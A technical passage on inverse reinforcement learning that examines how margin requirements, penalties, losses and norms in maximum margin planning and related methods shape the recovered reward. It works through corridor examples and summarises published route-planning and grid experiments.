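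If an L1 penalty, λ‖w‖₁, replaces the squared norm, the zero reward becomes optimal again once λ exceeds 9, because a unit of weight reduces the slack by at most 9, the largest entry of Δ. Ng and Russell's program has the same kind of critical penalty. Under the squared L2 norm, a weight of size ε adds only (λ/2)ε² to the objective, so a small enough weight always reduces the slack term by more than it increases the penalty.

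The penalty λ can still change which preferences the observer infers. When all policies are rivals instead of just one, the policy that alternates between states 1 and 2 can also affect the answer, since it has a loss of about 4.3. For λ up to about 6.8, the program returns (−4/9, −3/9, 7/9). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is (0, 0.09, 1), which is close to a true reward of (0, 0, 1). For λ above about 21, only the loss-maximising policy affects the answer, and the program returns Δ/λ. This rescales to (0, 0.58, 1), the reward from the first round of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. An agent with this reward would again turn down the gamble that the true reward favours.

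Ratliff and colleagues also suggest penalising the distance between the weights w and a prior guess. A heavy penalty then pulls the weights towards that guess instead of towards zero.

### Planning with the loss added to the reward

The objective has kinks wherever two policies tie for the maximum, so it has no gradient there. The subgradient method works anyway, by using the slope of any one of the tied policies. Each step goes as follows:

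1. Find the policy π* that is optimal for the reward plus the loss.
2. Compute g = μ(π*) − μ_E + λw.
3. Replace w by w − αg, where α is the step size.

The step raises the reward for features that the demonstration has more of than π*, and lowers it for features that π* has more of. When the two have the same feature expectations, only the shrinkage from λ remains.

The algorithm starts from w = 0. Without the loss, every policy would be optimal there, and a planner that happened to return the demonstration would leave the weights at zero permanently. With the loss, the planner in the corridor returns always-left, and the first step with α = 0.05 gives w = 0.05Δ = (−0.45, 0.045, 0.405). The planner next returns the policy that alternates between states 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the second step gives (−0.43, −0.15, 0.58), which begins to separate state 1 from state 2.

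With a fixed step size, the weights quickly reach a region around the minimiser and stay there without settling. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, the weights converge to the minimiser itself, but more slowly.

Route planners usually minimise costs, which are negative rewards, so the signs change. The demonstration's cost must now be lower than each rival's by at least the rival's loss, and the planner minimises the cost minus the loss. Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of bad places during training, which makes it harder for the demonstration to have the lowest cost. The subgradient becomes μ_E − μ(π*) + λw. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, write the objective in costs but print this difference in the order used for rewards. Following their formula as printed would raise the cost of the demonstrated route.

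Ratliff and colleagues also bound the loss of an observer who sees planning problems one at a time and updates the weights after each. If some weights w* achieve every required margin, the total loss over n problems grows at most roughly in proportion to ‖w*‖√(n log n), so the average loss per problem falls towards 0. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is weaker when the margins are hard to achieve, because ‖w*‖ must then be large.

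### When no reward fits the demonstrations

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this is often the case, because the demonstrator may make mistakes or the planner's model may omit something that affected the demonstrator's choices.

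Slack partly answers this, because it ensures that the program always has a solution. Suppose two demonstrations in the corridor go right, one goes left, and only these two policies are compared. For λ up to about 4.9, the program returns the same reward as it would from one rightward demonstration with a small λ. The two rightward demonstrations outweigh the leftward one, whose slack rises to 20. Squaring the slack gives more weight to the largest violation, which reduces the rightward margin from 10 to at most 3.3.

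Ratliff and colleagues also don't claim that the demonstrator has a reward. They aim to reproduce behaviour, and use the MDP to generate sensible candidate policies. Falling slightly short of the margin is acceptable for that purpose if the planned routes look right.

But slack doesn't account for why a demonstration falls short, so mistakes still affect the weights. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe a person who draws a path across uniform grass that swings wider than necessary around an obstacle. A tighter path over the same grass has a lower total cost whenever grass has a positive cost, so no positive cost makes the drawn path optimal. The drawn path's disadvantage is proportional to the cost of grass, so the updates keep pushing that cost towards 0, which in effect starts to bring back the zero reward for a single type of terrain. In one of their examples, the cost of grass fell so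 low that the planner no longer reproduced a second, achievable path.

One proposed fix is to divide each path's feature counts by the size of its visit counts before comparing the drawn and planned paths. On uniform grass, the two results then cancel and the cost doesn't change. In the example, this restored the second path. Another proposal is to require only that some path near the drawn one be optimal, which tolerates small errors but makes the objective non-convex.

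Ziebart and colleagues tested their objection on routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained each method on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 75.29% − 2.91 points = 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
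| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model, which gives every route a probability, did significantly better, though the margin method still beat the fastest route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a similar gap for driving routes in a set of metropolitan areas. With a linear reward, the margin method reproduced 42.4% of routes exactly and maximum entropy 45.2%, while travel time with hand-designed penalties reached 42.7%. With a sparse linear reward, the gap narrowed, with 48.5% for the margin method and 49.2% for maximum entropy. According to the paper, margin planning scales better because it needs only a shortest-path search, but it is less robust to real-world noise. These results support the objection for large collections of noisy trips, but they are weaker evidence about a few careful demonstrations by an engineer.

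### Route-planning experiments

In their own experiments, Ratliff and colleagues used a few careful demonstrations. In the first experiment, they drew a single path on a satellite image, learned costs from it, and ran the planner on a different part of the map. The features were five colour classes and smoothed versions of them. One path along a road was enough to make the planner follow roads, and one through the trees was enough to make it keep to the trees.

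In the second experiment, the features came from a helicopter's laser scans. The learned routes often matched the teacher's on new terrain. Where the routes differed, the learned ones still avoided buildings and grass and kept to the roads.

The researchers compared maximum margin planning with two alternatives. The first, a classifier trained to predict the teacher's next move, was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its errors added up to poor paths. The second learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. Its maps looked right but evidently got the trade-offs between terrains wrong. They produced significantly worse routes, even though the trainer had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning.

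These planners used A*, a fast search algorithm that needs every cost to be positive. Ratliff and colleagues therefore move the weights back into the permitted range after each step. This directly excludes a cost of zero, but not a uniform cost. In a task that ends at a goal, a uniform cost favours the shortest path, so it isn't degenerate, but it contains no information about terrain.

Nearly uniform costs did appear in practice. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave the program only a constant feature and versions of a greyscale aerial image blurred to different degrees. No weighted sum of these described the roads well. The learned map had a high cost almost everywhere, and the planner planned a nearly straight path to the goal.

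### Boosting in new features

Their remedy, MMPBoost, creates features during training:

1. Fit the costs with the current features, and plan a path with the loss subtracted.
2. Label the places on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Apply it to the whole map, add the result as a new feature, and repeat.

With the same blurred images, the first new feature was largely a road detector, and the planned routes matched the teacher's much better. In a second test, the method learned to avoid obstacles from 301 short stretches of remote-controlled driving. After a few rounds, its average loss was below that of a cost system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. In a third test, it learned a rough guide for a slow planner that chooses footsteps for a two-legged robot. At the planner's usual setting, the learned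 guide reduced the number of search nodes by a factor of about 11 on average compared with a hand-built one.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that each classifier uses only the demonstrated path and the current best path, so it does not account for a new feature's effects elsewhere on the map.

*Learning to Search* adds the corrections to the logarithm of the cost, so the cost is always positive and training starts from a uniform cost of 1 instead of zero. On a similar image problem, linear maximum margin planning again produced shortest paths, while the logarithmic version learned to follow the teacher's preferences within six rounds. Exponentiating allows much larger differences in cost between terrains than the linear version could produce from the same features.

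### A margin on action values

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, move the margin from whole policies back to single actions. They learn a score q(s, a) for each action in each state and require the expert's action to score at least 1 more than any other. For each recorded state, the shortfall is

max over a of [q(s, a) + l(s, a)] − q(s, a_E)

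where a_E is the expert's action and l is 0 for that action and 1 for the rest. This is an ordinary large-margin classifier, and it needs no planner. If all scores are zero, the shortfall is 1 in every state.

A classifier on its own ignores where actions lead. Piot and colleagues therefore treat q as the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. For a recorded move from s to s′ by action a, the reward implied by these values is estimated as

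q(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of q(s′, a′)

The objective also includes a penalty of λ times the average absolute size of this estimate. Like Ng and Russell's L1 penalty, it favours rewards that are zero in most places. If the recorded moves cover every action in every state, a large enough λ makes the solution zero again, because both the penalty and the reduction in shortfall grow in proportion to the size of q when q is small.

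The data matter as much as λ. Suppose the observer of the corridor has recorded only the expert's moves. Scoring every right move 0 and every left move −1 gives the full margin, and the penalty is 0 because the implied reward for every right move is 0. But the implied reward for every left move is −1, so the reward is another copy of the policy. If the data instead contain each of the six possible moves once, this solution has a penalty of λ/2. A single reward of about 1.23 for going right in state 2 also gives the full margin, with a penalty of only 0.21λ. Including moves the expert didn't make therefore shifts the solution towards a reward for reaching the right-hand end.

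The experiments fit this pattern. On 100 random environments, the penalty gave only a slight advantage over the plain classifier when the data came from the expert alone, but a much larger one when Piot and colleagues added 100 short random trajectories. In a simulated highway task with the extra data, the penalized classifier built only 30 small decision trees and performed about as well as a competing inverse reinforcement learning method that used 3,645 hand-chosen features. The true rewards were sparse in both tests, which suits the penalty. The combined objective is non-convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution.

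## Does the size of the required margin change the recovered reward?

Piot and colleagues require the expert's action to score at least 1 more than any other, and Komanduru and Honorio use the same margin for differences in next-state value. The expert's behaviour does not determine this number. Whether a different margin would give a different reward depends on whether anything else in the optimization problem has a fixed size, such as a bound on the rewards or a penalty on their norm.

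### Hard margins

Komanduru and Honorio's hard-margin program, which looks for the smallest reward with a margin of at least 1 in every state, fixes no other size. Suppose the observer asks for a margin of c instead. If every margin of R is at least 1, every margin of cR is at least c, because F_ai(cR) = c(F_ai R). Dividing by c turns any reward that meets the new requirement into one that meets the old. Every candidate's norm grows by the same factor, so the smallest candidate stays the smallest, and

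solution with margin c = c × solution with margin 1

In the corridor, raising the margin to 10 changes the recovered reward from (−0.1, 0, 1) to (−1, 0, 10). Both rewards rank all policies the same way. For this reason, *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, calls the constant margin arbitrary. The argument holds for any norm, and for margins that differ between states, as long as the observer multiplies them all by the same number.

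### Margins under a bound

A bound on the rewards limits how large a margin the observer can ask for. Let every entry in the corridor lie between −1 and 1. Raising r2 or lowering r0 never reduces a margin, so the largest margins come from r2 = 1 and r0 = −1. The margin in state 0 is then 1.9 + 0.1r1, and the margin in state 2 is 1 − r1. A higher r1 increases one and reduces the other, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal:

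1.9 + 0.1r1 = 1 − r1, so r1 = −0.9/1.1 ≈ −0.82

Both margins are then about 1.82, and the margin in state 1 is larger because it is their sum. Only the reward (−1, −0.82, 1) gives a smallest margin this large, so a program that requires a margin of 2 has no solution.

Below the limit, the bound can change the reward without changing the preferences. Without the bound, the reward with the smallest L1 norm for a margin of 1.5 would be (−0.15, 0, 1.5). With the bound, every entry is 0.5 lower, giving (−0.65, −0.5, 1).

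The longer the corridor, the smaller the margin that every state can meet. In a corridor with states 0 to 100, the margin in any state between the ends is the value of the state to its right minus the value of the state to its left. The margins in the odd-numbered states therefore add up to the value of state 100 minus the value of state 0. Values lie between −10 and 10 when γ = 0.9, so these fifty margins total at most 20, and at least one of them is 0.4 or less. This rules out a margin of 1 in every state, which is easy to attain in a corridor with three states.

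A fixed margin can also make the result sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that without extra restrictions, similar environments have similar sets of rewards that explain the expert. It lists a required margin among the restrictions that break this continuity, because a small change in the transitions can leave no reward that meets the margin. This happens in the corridor when the required margin is close to the largest attainable one. If the observer wrongly estimates that going left from state 2 fails once in a hundred attempts, the largest attainable margin falls from 1.818 to about 1.817, and a program that requires 1.818 has no solution.

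### Slack and the penalty weight

Maximum margin planning lets the demonstration fall short of its margins at a price, and it adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂². Suppose the observer multiplies the loss by c. Writing the weights as w = cv turns the objective into

max over π of [cv·μ(π) + cL(π)] − cv·μ_E + (λ/2)c²‖v‖₂²

= c × { max over π of [v·μ(π) + L(π)] − v·μ_E + (cλ/2)‖v‖₂² }

The expression in braces is the original objective with penalty weight cλ, so the solution is c times the one the original loss gives at that weight. Making the loss larger also makes the penalty heavier relative to the slack.

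In the corridor, increasing the required margin without changing λ can reverse an agent's choice. With λ = 5 and a loss of 1 for each wrong action, the program returns (−0.44, −0.33, 0.78), which becomes (0, 0.09, 1) when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With the same λ and a loss of 5, it returns (−1.8, 0.18, 1.62), which is five times the solution for λ = 25 and a loss of 1, and rescales to (0, 0.58, 1). An agent choosing between staying in state 1 and gambling on state 2 or state 0 gambles under the first reward and stays under the second. Dividing λ by 5 when the loss was raised would have kept the preferences the same.

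The problem arises because the slack grows in proportion to the weights while the penalty grows with their square. If the program squares the slack, both terms grow with the square of the weights, so multiplying the loss by c only multiplies the weights by c. An L1 penalty with unsquared slack has the same effect. Ratliff and colleagues squared the slack in their route-planning experiments, so the units of their loss did not affect the learned preferences.

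Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, treat the same difficulty in classifiers that predict whole structures, such as the parse tree of a sentence. They compare a margin that grows with the loss with a fixed margin of 1 whose violations are penalized more heavily when the loss is larger. Under the fixed margin, multiplying the loss by a constant and dividing the slack penalty by the same constant leaves the weights unchanged. When the margin grows with the loss, the features must also be rescaled to keep the weights unchanged. This matters little for an inferred reward, because without rescaling the features, the reward is only multiplied by a constant.

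Their other objection, which is more serious here, is that a margin that grows with the loss can give a great deal of influence to alternatives that nobody would confuse with the right answer. The always-left policy has this influence in the corridor when the penalty is heavy. The fixed-margin version avoids this, but it is harder to combine with a planner, which needs a quantity it can add up step by step. As *Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (2015) explains, the fixed-margin version requires maximising a product of the loss and the margin violation, and a product does not break down into separate parts as a sum does.

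### Experiments that vary the scale

The effect of scale varies across published experiments, which is consistent with this analysis. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied why low discount factors work badly when an agent approximates its values instead of storing one per state. They trained agents on a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end. One hypothesis was that the gap in value between the best and second-best action becomes too small. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger, but neither early nor final performance changed significantly. They proposed instead that the gaps differ too much in size from state to state. Their learner was linear, and they warn that scale can matter a great deal in deep reinforcement learning.

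Two studies from 2026 find that the size of the margin matters in more complicated methods. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first recovers action values with a required margin between them, then derives a reward. In three simulated mazes, margin size affected the success rate more than either of the other two settings tested, and a margin of 1 was the most reliable. According to the paper, a margin that is too large may conflict with another part of the objective or suppress actions that are nearly optimal. However, the experiment held the weight on the margin term constant, so part of the effect may come from changing the balance between the terms.

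*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) trains a language model to produce text that is indistinguishable from expert text under a learned reward. The reward has a fixed target for each kind of text, 0.5 for the expert's and −0.5 for the model's in the main experiments. Setting the targets further apart lowered a four-billion-parameter model's average performance on four benchmarks. The paper also suggests that targets too close together may make the two kinds of text harder to distinguish by their reward.

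### Equal margins in every state

The pattern of margins changes the shape of the reward even in the hard-margin program. With a margin of 1 in every state of the corridor, the program returns (−0.1, 0, 1), which penalises the start state. If the observer requires a margin of 0.9 in state 0 and 1 in state 2, it returns (0, 0, 1), with no penalty.

Discounting causes the difference. When the only reward is at the goal, a wrong move delays that reward, and the delay reduces the discounted return by less when the goal is further away. The reward (0, 0, 1) therefore has a margin of 1 in state 2 and only 0.9 in state 0. Increasing the goal reward to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, would raise the smaller margin to 1. Adding a penalty of 0.1 in the start state instead would also raise it to 1, with a total norm of only 1.1, so the program's solution uses the penalty.

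In a corridor with n states and a goal reward of 1 at the right-hand end, the margin in the start state is γ^(n−2). For three to ten states, the program fills the gap by giving the start state a reward of

−(1 − γ^(n−2))

and every other state short of the goal a reward of 0.

| States in the corridor | Start-state margin from the goal reward alone | Recovered start reward | Goal reward needed without a penalty |
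|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.43 | −0.57 | 2.32 |

Only the start state needs a penalty because going left there delays the agent by one step, while going left in the middle of the corridor delays it by two. With eleven states, the margin in state 2 also becomes too small, and the program raises the goal reward to 1.10.

The penalty can mislead an agent that starts outside the ten-state corridor. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in ten steps by entering the corridor at state 0, or in eleven steps through a side passage. If the expert cares only about the goal, the corridor is worth 3.49 and the side passage 3.14. The recovered penalty lowers the corridor's value to 2.97, so the agent takes the longer side passage.

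A bound on the rewards distorts the shape further. In the ten-state corridor, the start and goal rewards differ by 1.57 for each unit of margin, so if all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this shape fits only up to a margin of about 1.27. A margin of 1.3 is attainable only if the middle states have unequal rewards.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) solves nearly the same problem for a different purpose. It starts from a policy that an agent should learn and uses a linear program to find rewards between −1 and 1 that maximize the smallest gap between the right action and any other. One test used a 60-state chain with γ = 0.95, in which the task ends at the goal. The program could choose one reward for the goal and another shared by all the other states.

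| Reward | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal and −1 per step | 0.0509 |

The gap is smallest at the far end of the chain, where a goal reward of 1 gives 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024. A step penalty of the same size gives a gap twenty times larger, so the program sets both to their maximum size. Agents also learned faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward alone. When each state could have its own reward, the program returned a jagged sequence of rewards along the chain.

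These are improvements for training an agent but errors for inferring what an expert wants, because the recovered reward would penalize every step even if the expert cared only about the goal. Based on the findings of van Seijen and colleagues, margins of similar size in every state may also make a reward easier to learn from, which is a reason to ask for equal margins when the reward will be used for training, but not when it is meant to explain the expert.

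### The loss as part of the reward

In maximum margin planning, the designer chooses a loss that sets the margin required over each policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) notes that this choice directly affects the algorithm's performance. It also affects which preferences the observer attributes to the expert. In the table below, only the margin over the other deterministic policies changes. The corridor expert, the start in state 0 and the L2 norm stay the same, and the penalty weight λ is small enough that the expert achieves every margin in full.

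| Margin required over each policy | Recovered weights | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted number of wrong actions | (−0.44, −0.33, 0.78) | (0, 0.09, 1) |
| The same, but going left in state 2 counts three times | (0, −1.67, 1.67) | (0.5, 0, 1) |
| 1 for every policy | (−0.005, −0.128, 0.133) | (0.47, 0, 1) |

The first loss makes state 0 the worst state, while the other two make state 1 the worst. The expert's behaviour is the same in all three rows, so the ranking of these two states comes entirely from the designer's choice of loss.

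The first row has the same shape as the hard-margin reward (−0.1, 0, 1), which also rescales to (0, 0.09, 1). Each wrong action by a rival policy lowers its return by γ times the margin in that state, and the expert's total margin over the rival is the sum of these reductions, each discounted according to when the action is taken. A margin of 1/0.9 in every state is therefore enough to cover a loss of 1 per wrong action. In the corridor, the program returns a reward with exactly that margin in states 0 and 2. A loss that counts mistakes has the same effect as requiring equal margins in every state.

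Ratliff and colleagues use this influence deliberately. They suggest that a designer who knows certain actions are poor choices should give them a high loss, which forces the program to separate the demonstration from them by a large margin. This is sensible when the aim is a good planner. But the learned costs then reflect the designer's opinions too, so they can mislead someone who later reads them as evidence of what the teacher cared about.

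### Reading the magnitude of a learned reward

Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it changes no preferences, so the individual entries mean little, but neither change affects the ratio of two differences. In (−0.1, 0, 1), the reward rises by 0.1 from state 0 to state 1 and by 1 from state 1 to state 2. This ratio of one to ten stays the same if the observer requires a margin of 50.

Economists who study travel read ratios this way when they divide the weight a traveller gives to time by the weight given to money. The result is a value of time, in pounds per hour, for example. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of inverse methods for transport, accepts such readings only if the scale has been normalised and time and cost are unrelated to factors the model leaves out.

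Ratios between rewards recovered by a margin program also depend on the pattern of margins and the choice of norm, so they need to be read with caution. Sowerby and colleagues used a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where the original rewards were 1 for the goal, −1 for the lava and −0.04 per step. Their program, which also required the policy to remain optimal at a lower discount factor, returned 0.61, −1 and −0.02. These numbers suggest that the lava is 1.6 times as bad as the goal is good, although the two were equal in size in the original rewards.

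If rewards may depend on actions, behaviour determines them even less. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers a model in which the expert chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. Even if we know exactly how often the expert takes each action, we can recover the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state. Changing this function can change the ratios between rewards without changing the expert's behaviour.

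A practical check is to solve the problem again with other margins, losses and norms and keep only the conclusions that hold every time. In the corridor, state 2 always has the highest reward, which follows from the optimality conditions, but the order of states 0 and 1 depends on the choice of margin, loss and norm.

The size of the recovered reward doesn't measure how strongly the expert prefers one thing to another, because the program recovers the same reward from weak and strong preferences that produce the same behaviour. Comparing the sizes of two experts' rewards doesn't show whose preferences are stronger either. The hard-margin reward has an L1 norm of 2 for the expert who stays in state 0 and 1.1 for the one who always goes right. The first norm is larger because β is smaller for that expert.

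Any other quantity measured in units of reward has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues let the observer specify how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum, and they point out that these allowances must be rescaled whenever the reward is. In a language model experiment, they reported how often the learned reward preferred the optimal response to a nearly optimal one, partly because the shortfall depends on the reward's scale.

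Developers train language models with rewards learned from people's comparisons, and the size of these rewards also depends partly on the set-up. In one common design, an annotator picks the best of N responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that the difference between the learned rewards of two responses grows linearly with N. It grows faster when the model being sampled often generates responses that rank between the two. A larger difference may therefore reflect a larger N rather than a stronger preference.

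A margin can show how strongly people prefer one response to another if it comes from their ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a training objective proposed for Llama 2, a language model from Meta, in which the better response must outscore the worse by a margin taken from human ratings. The more strongly annotators prefer one response, the larger the margin. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour contain no such ratings, so in inverse reinforcement learning the observer has to choose the margin.

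## When does a margin requirement rule out the expert's true reward?

Requiring a positive margin assumes that the expert prefers its own action to every alternative. But an expert may have two equally good options and take one out of habit. The true reward then gives a margin of 0, so a method that requires a positive margin excludes the true reward along with the zero reward.

### Two routes of equal length

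Suppose an agent in a start cell can move to an upper cell or a lower cell. From either of these it can go on to a goal, where it stays, or back to the start. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.9, and the expert always takes the upper route. Writing rs, ru, rl and rg for the rewards of the start, upper, lower and goal cells, the expert's margins are

- Start cell: ru − rl
- Upper cell and lower cell: 1.9rg − 0.9ru − rs

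Both routes reach the goal at the same time, so the goal reward cancels when they are compared from the start cell. The margin there is 0 under the true reward, so the true reward satisfies weak optimality, as does the zero reward. With a required margin of m, ru must exceed rl by at least m, which excludes the true reward for any positive m, however small.

With a margin of 1, Komanduru and Honorio's hard-margin program returns 0 for the start and upper cells, −1 for the lower cell and 0.53 for the goal. The penalty on the lower cell is almost twice the goal reward, although the expert doesn't mind that cell. If the upper route became two steps longer, an agent trained on this reward would still take it. A smaller margin would only shrink every entry in proportion.

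The observer cannot tell from the output that the margin requirement has ruled out the true reward. The strict separability β only measures how well some reward, not necessarily the true one, can separate the expert from the alternatives. The recovered reward has an L1 norm of 1.53, so β is about 0.66, which makes the problem look easy.

Ng and Russell's program allows the true reward. With R_max = 1 and a penalty weight λ between 2 and 3.8, it returns exactly the true reward. But with λ between 0.8 and 1, it assigns a reward of −1 to the lower cell and 0 to the upper cell, because breaking the tie raises the total margin.

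Exact ties between routes usually come from the layout of a task and from sparse rewards, both of which are common. They would almost never occur if rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range. Ng and Russell's 5 × 5 grid has ties because it is symmetric about the diagonal from the start to the goal. In the four diagonal squares short of the goal, moving up and moving right are equally good. Requiring strict optimality in every state would therefore have excluded the true reward in the first published test of the method.

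When rewards are unbounded, a fixed margin excludes only rewards with ties. Bounding the rewards makes the margin exclude near-ties too. For example, the corridor reward (0, 0.8, 1) becomes (−1, 0.6, 1) when stretched to fill the range from −1 to 1. Its margin in state 2 is then only 0.4, so a required margin of 1 rules it out.

### Randomising, noisy and partly observed experts

An indifferent expert may also vary its choice. Let the true reward in the corridor be (0, 1, 1), so that the expert doesn't care whether it is in state 1 or state 2, and suppose it tosses a coin each time it is in state 2. If the observer treats both recorded actions as the expert's and demands a margin of 1 for each over the other, the requirements are

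V(2) − V(1) ≥ 1 and V(1) − V(2) ≥ 1

They add up to 0 ≥ 2, so no reward meets them.

The observer learns more from the coin tosses than from a fixed choice. An optimal expert takes two actions in the same state only if they are equally good, so the observer can infer that V(1) = V(2), and hence that r1 = r2. If we add this equation as a constraint and require margins only over actions the expert never takes, Ng and Russell's program with R_max = 1 returns (−1, 1, 1) for λ below 1 and (−1, 0, 0) for λ between 1 and 2. Both represent the same preferences as the true reward.

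Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the expert as choosing with equal probability among all the best actions under each candidate reward and never taking any other. An action that such an expert never takes must be strictly worse, so the strict inequality follows from the expert's behaviour. A zero reward makes all actions equally good, so it explains only an expert who chooses evenly among all the available actions in every state.

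The convention can fail when the record doesn't show a tie. If an expert chooses between two equally good actions by tossing a fair coin, there is a 1 in 16 chance that five visits will all show the same action, and an observer who saw only those visits would wrongly infer a preference. An expert with a fixed habit, like the one who always takes the upper route, never reveals the tie.

Experts also make mistakes, which can look like indifference between actions. Melo and Lopes allow for this by assuming that the expert takes each of the best actions with one probability and each of the other actions with another, typically lower, probability. How often the expert takes each action can therefore show which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are, because a slightly worse action is as likely as a disastrous one. This model supports a strict inequality between the best actions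 and the others, but gives no basis for a margin of any particular size.

If the observer has seen only some of the states, the behaviour supports even fewer conditions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines the set of rewards that make a policy optimal on a chosen subset of states. Suppose the corridor expert starts in state 1 and goes right, so it never visits state 0. The observer learns only that no state has a higher reward than state 2. The reward (0.99, 0, 1) fits this behaviour, although it would make an agent placed in state 0 stay there. If the observer guesses that the expert would also go right from state 0 and requires a margin for that action, the guess excludes this reward.

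### Actions with identical effects

When an alternative action has exactly the same effect as the expert's action, F_ai is zero, so no state reward gives the expert's action a positive margin over the alternative.

This happens even if two actions have the same effect in only one state. If the corridor has a third action, staying put, that action has the same effect in state 2 as going right. The hard-margin program then has no solution for the expert who always goes right, even though the reward (0, 0, 1) explains that expert's behavior. Grid worlds have the same problem at their walls. So does any task with an absorbing goal, because every action taken at the goal has the same effect.

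An observer who knows the transition probabilities can drop that comparison and lose no information. If the transitions are estimated, sampling error turns the zero vector into a small random one, and the program still requires a margin of 1 from it. If no entry of the vector exceeds ε, this takes a reward with an L1 norm of at least 1/ε, and the shape of that reward depends on the noise. More data makes ε smaller and the reward larger. Komanduru and Honorio's check that the norm is well below 1/ε catches this case, but not the case of the two equal routes, where the norm is small.

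### Continuous states

Dexter and colleagues assume strict separability, with a single β > 0 for all states between −1 and 1. They say this doesn't narrow the method's scope, because every problem with a strictly optimal solution satisfies the assumption for some β.

This is correct for the experts they study, because the margin changes continuously with the state, and a continuous function that is positive on a closed interval has a positive minimum. But they also assume, "for simplicity", that the expert takes the same action a1 in every state. With finitely many states, an observer can always relabel the actions to make this true. With continuous states, relabelling where an expert switches actions generally makes the transition probabilities jump, and the guarantee needs a limit on how fast the margin changes between states.

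A simple example shows what goes wrong. An agent at position s, between −1 and 1, makes a single choice. Going right leads permanently to room A with probability (1 + s)/2 and otherwise to room B, and going left swaps these probabilities. Room A pays 1 per step and room B pays 0, so with γ = 0.9 their values differ by 10. The margin of right over left is

((1 + s)/2 − (1 − s)/2) × 10 = 10s

The expert goes right when s is positive and left when it is negative, so its margin is 10|s|. The margin is positive everywhere except at s = 0, but it gets arbitrarily close to zero near that point. A required margin of 1 therefore rules out the true reward, because the margin is below 1 whenever |s| < 0.1. Multiplying the reward by 10 shrinks this region to |s| < 0.01 but does not eliminate it.

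Checking only a finite set of states can hide the problem. If the checked states nearest to the switching point are 0.05 away, a margin of 1 requires the two rooms to differ in value by 20. If they are 0.005 away, the difference must be 200. The recovered reward therefore grows as the observer checks states that are closer together, when it should converge. The observer can avoid this by requiring no margin in a band around the switching point, which the demonstrations locate at least roughly, but has to choose the band's width.

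### Demonstrations that conflict

Ties leave a true reward for the margin to exclude. When the expert's goal changes over time, there may be no single true reward to begin with. Take the corridor with the extra action of staying put, and let the expert patrol from one end to the other and back. It goes right from state 0, left from state 2, and in state 1 it sometimes goes right and sometimes left, but never stays. If one fixed reward explains all of these moves, then

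- State 0: V(1) ≥ V(0)
- State 1: V(2) ≥ V(1) and V(0) ≥ V(1)
- State 2: V(1) ≥ V(2)

All three values must be equal, so only constant rewards fit, and an L1 penalty selects r = 0. Zhu and colleagues describe the original program as infeasible in such cases, or feasible only at r = 0. With weak inequalities, r = 0 is always feasible.

Adding the current target to the state would remove the conflict, since the expert always heads for its target. But on a 48 × 48 grid this turns 2,304 states into about 5.3 million. Zhu and colleagues split the record instead:

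1. Cut the recorded trajectory wherever the subgoal changes.
2. In each segment, keep only the states the expert visited and the transitions among them.
3. Rescale each row of transition probabilities to sum to 1. If an action leads only to states outside the segment, treat it as leaving the agent in place.
4. Solve the original program for each segment, which gives one reward per subgoal.

They tested this on a 48 × 48 grid in which an expert seeks a single rewarded square. When the expert reaches it, the reward moves to a random square. The expert has five actions, including staying, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The record contained 2,022 actions and 48 changes of reward location. With λ = 0.5 and R_max = 100, the largest recovered reward was on the correct square in every segment. The predicted actions matched the expert's 94% of the time. Each segment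 took about 9 milliseconds, for a total of 432 milliseconds.

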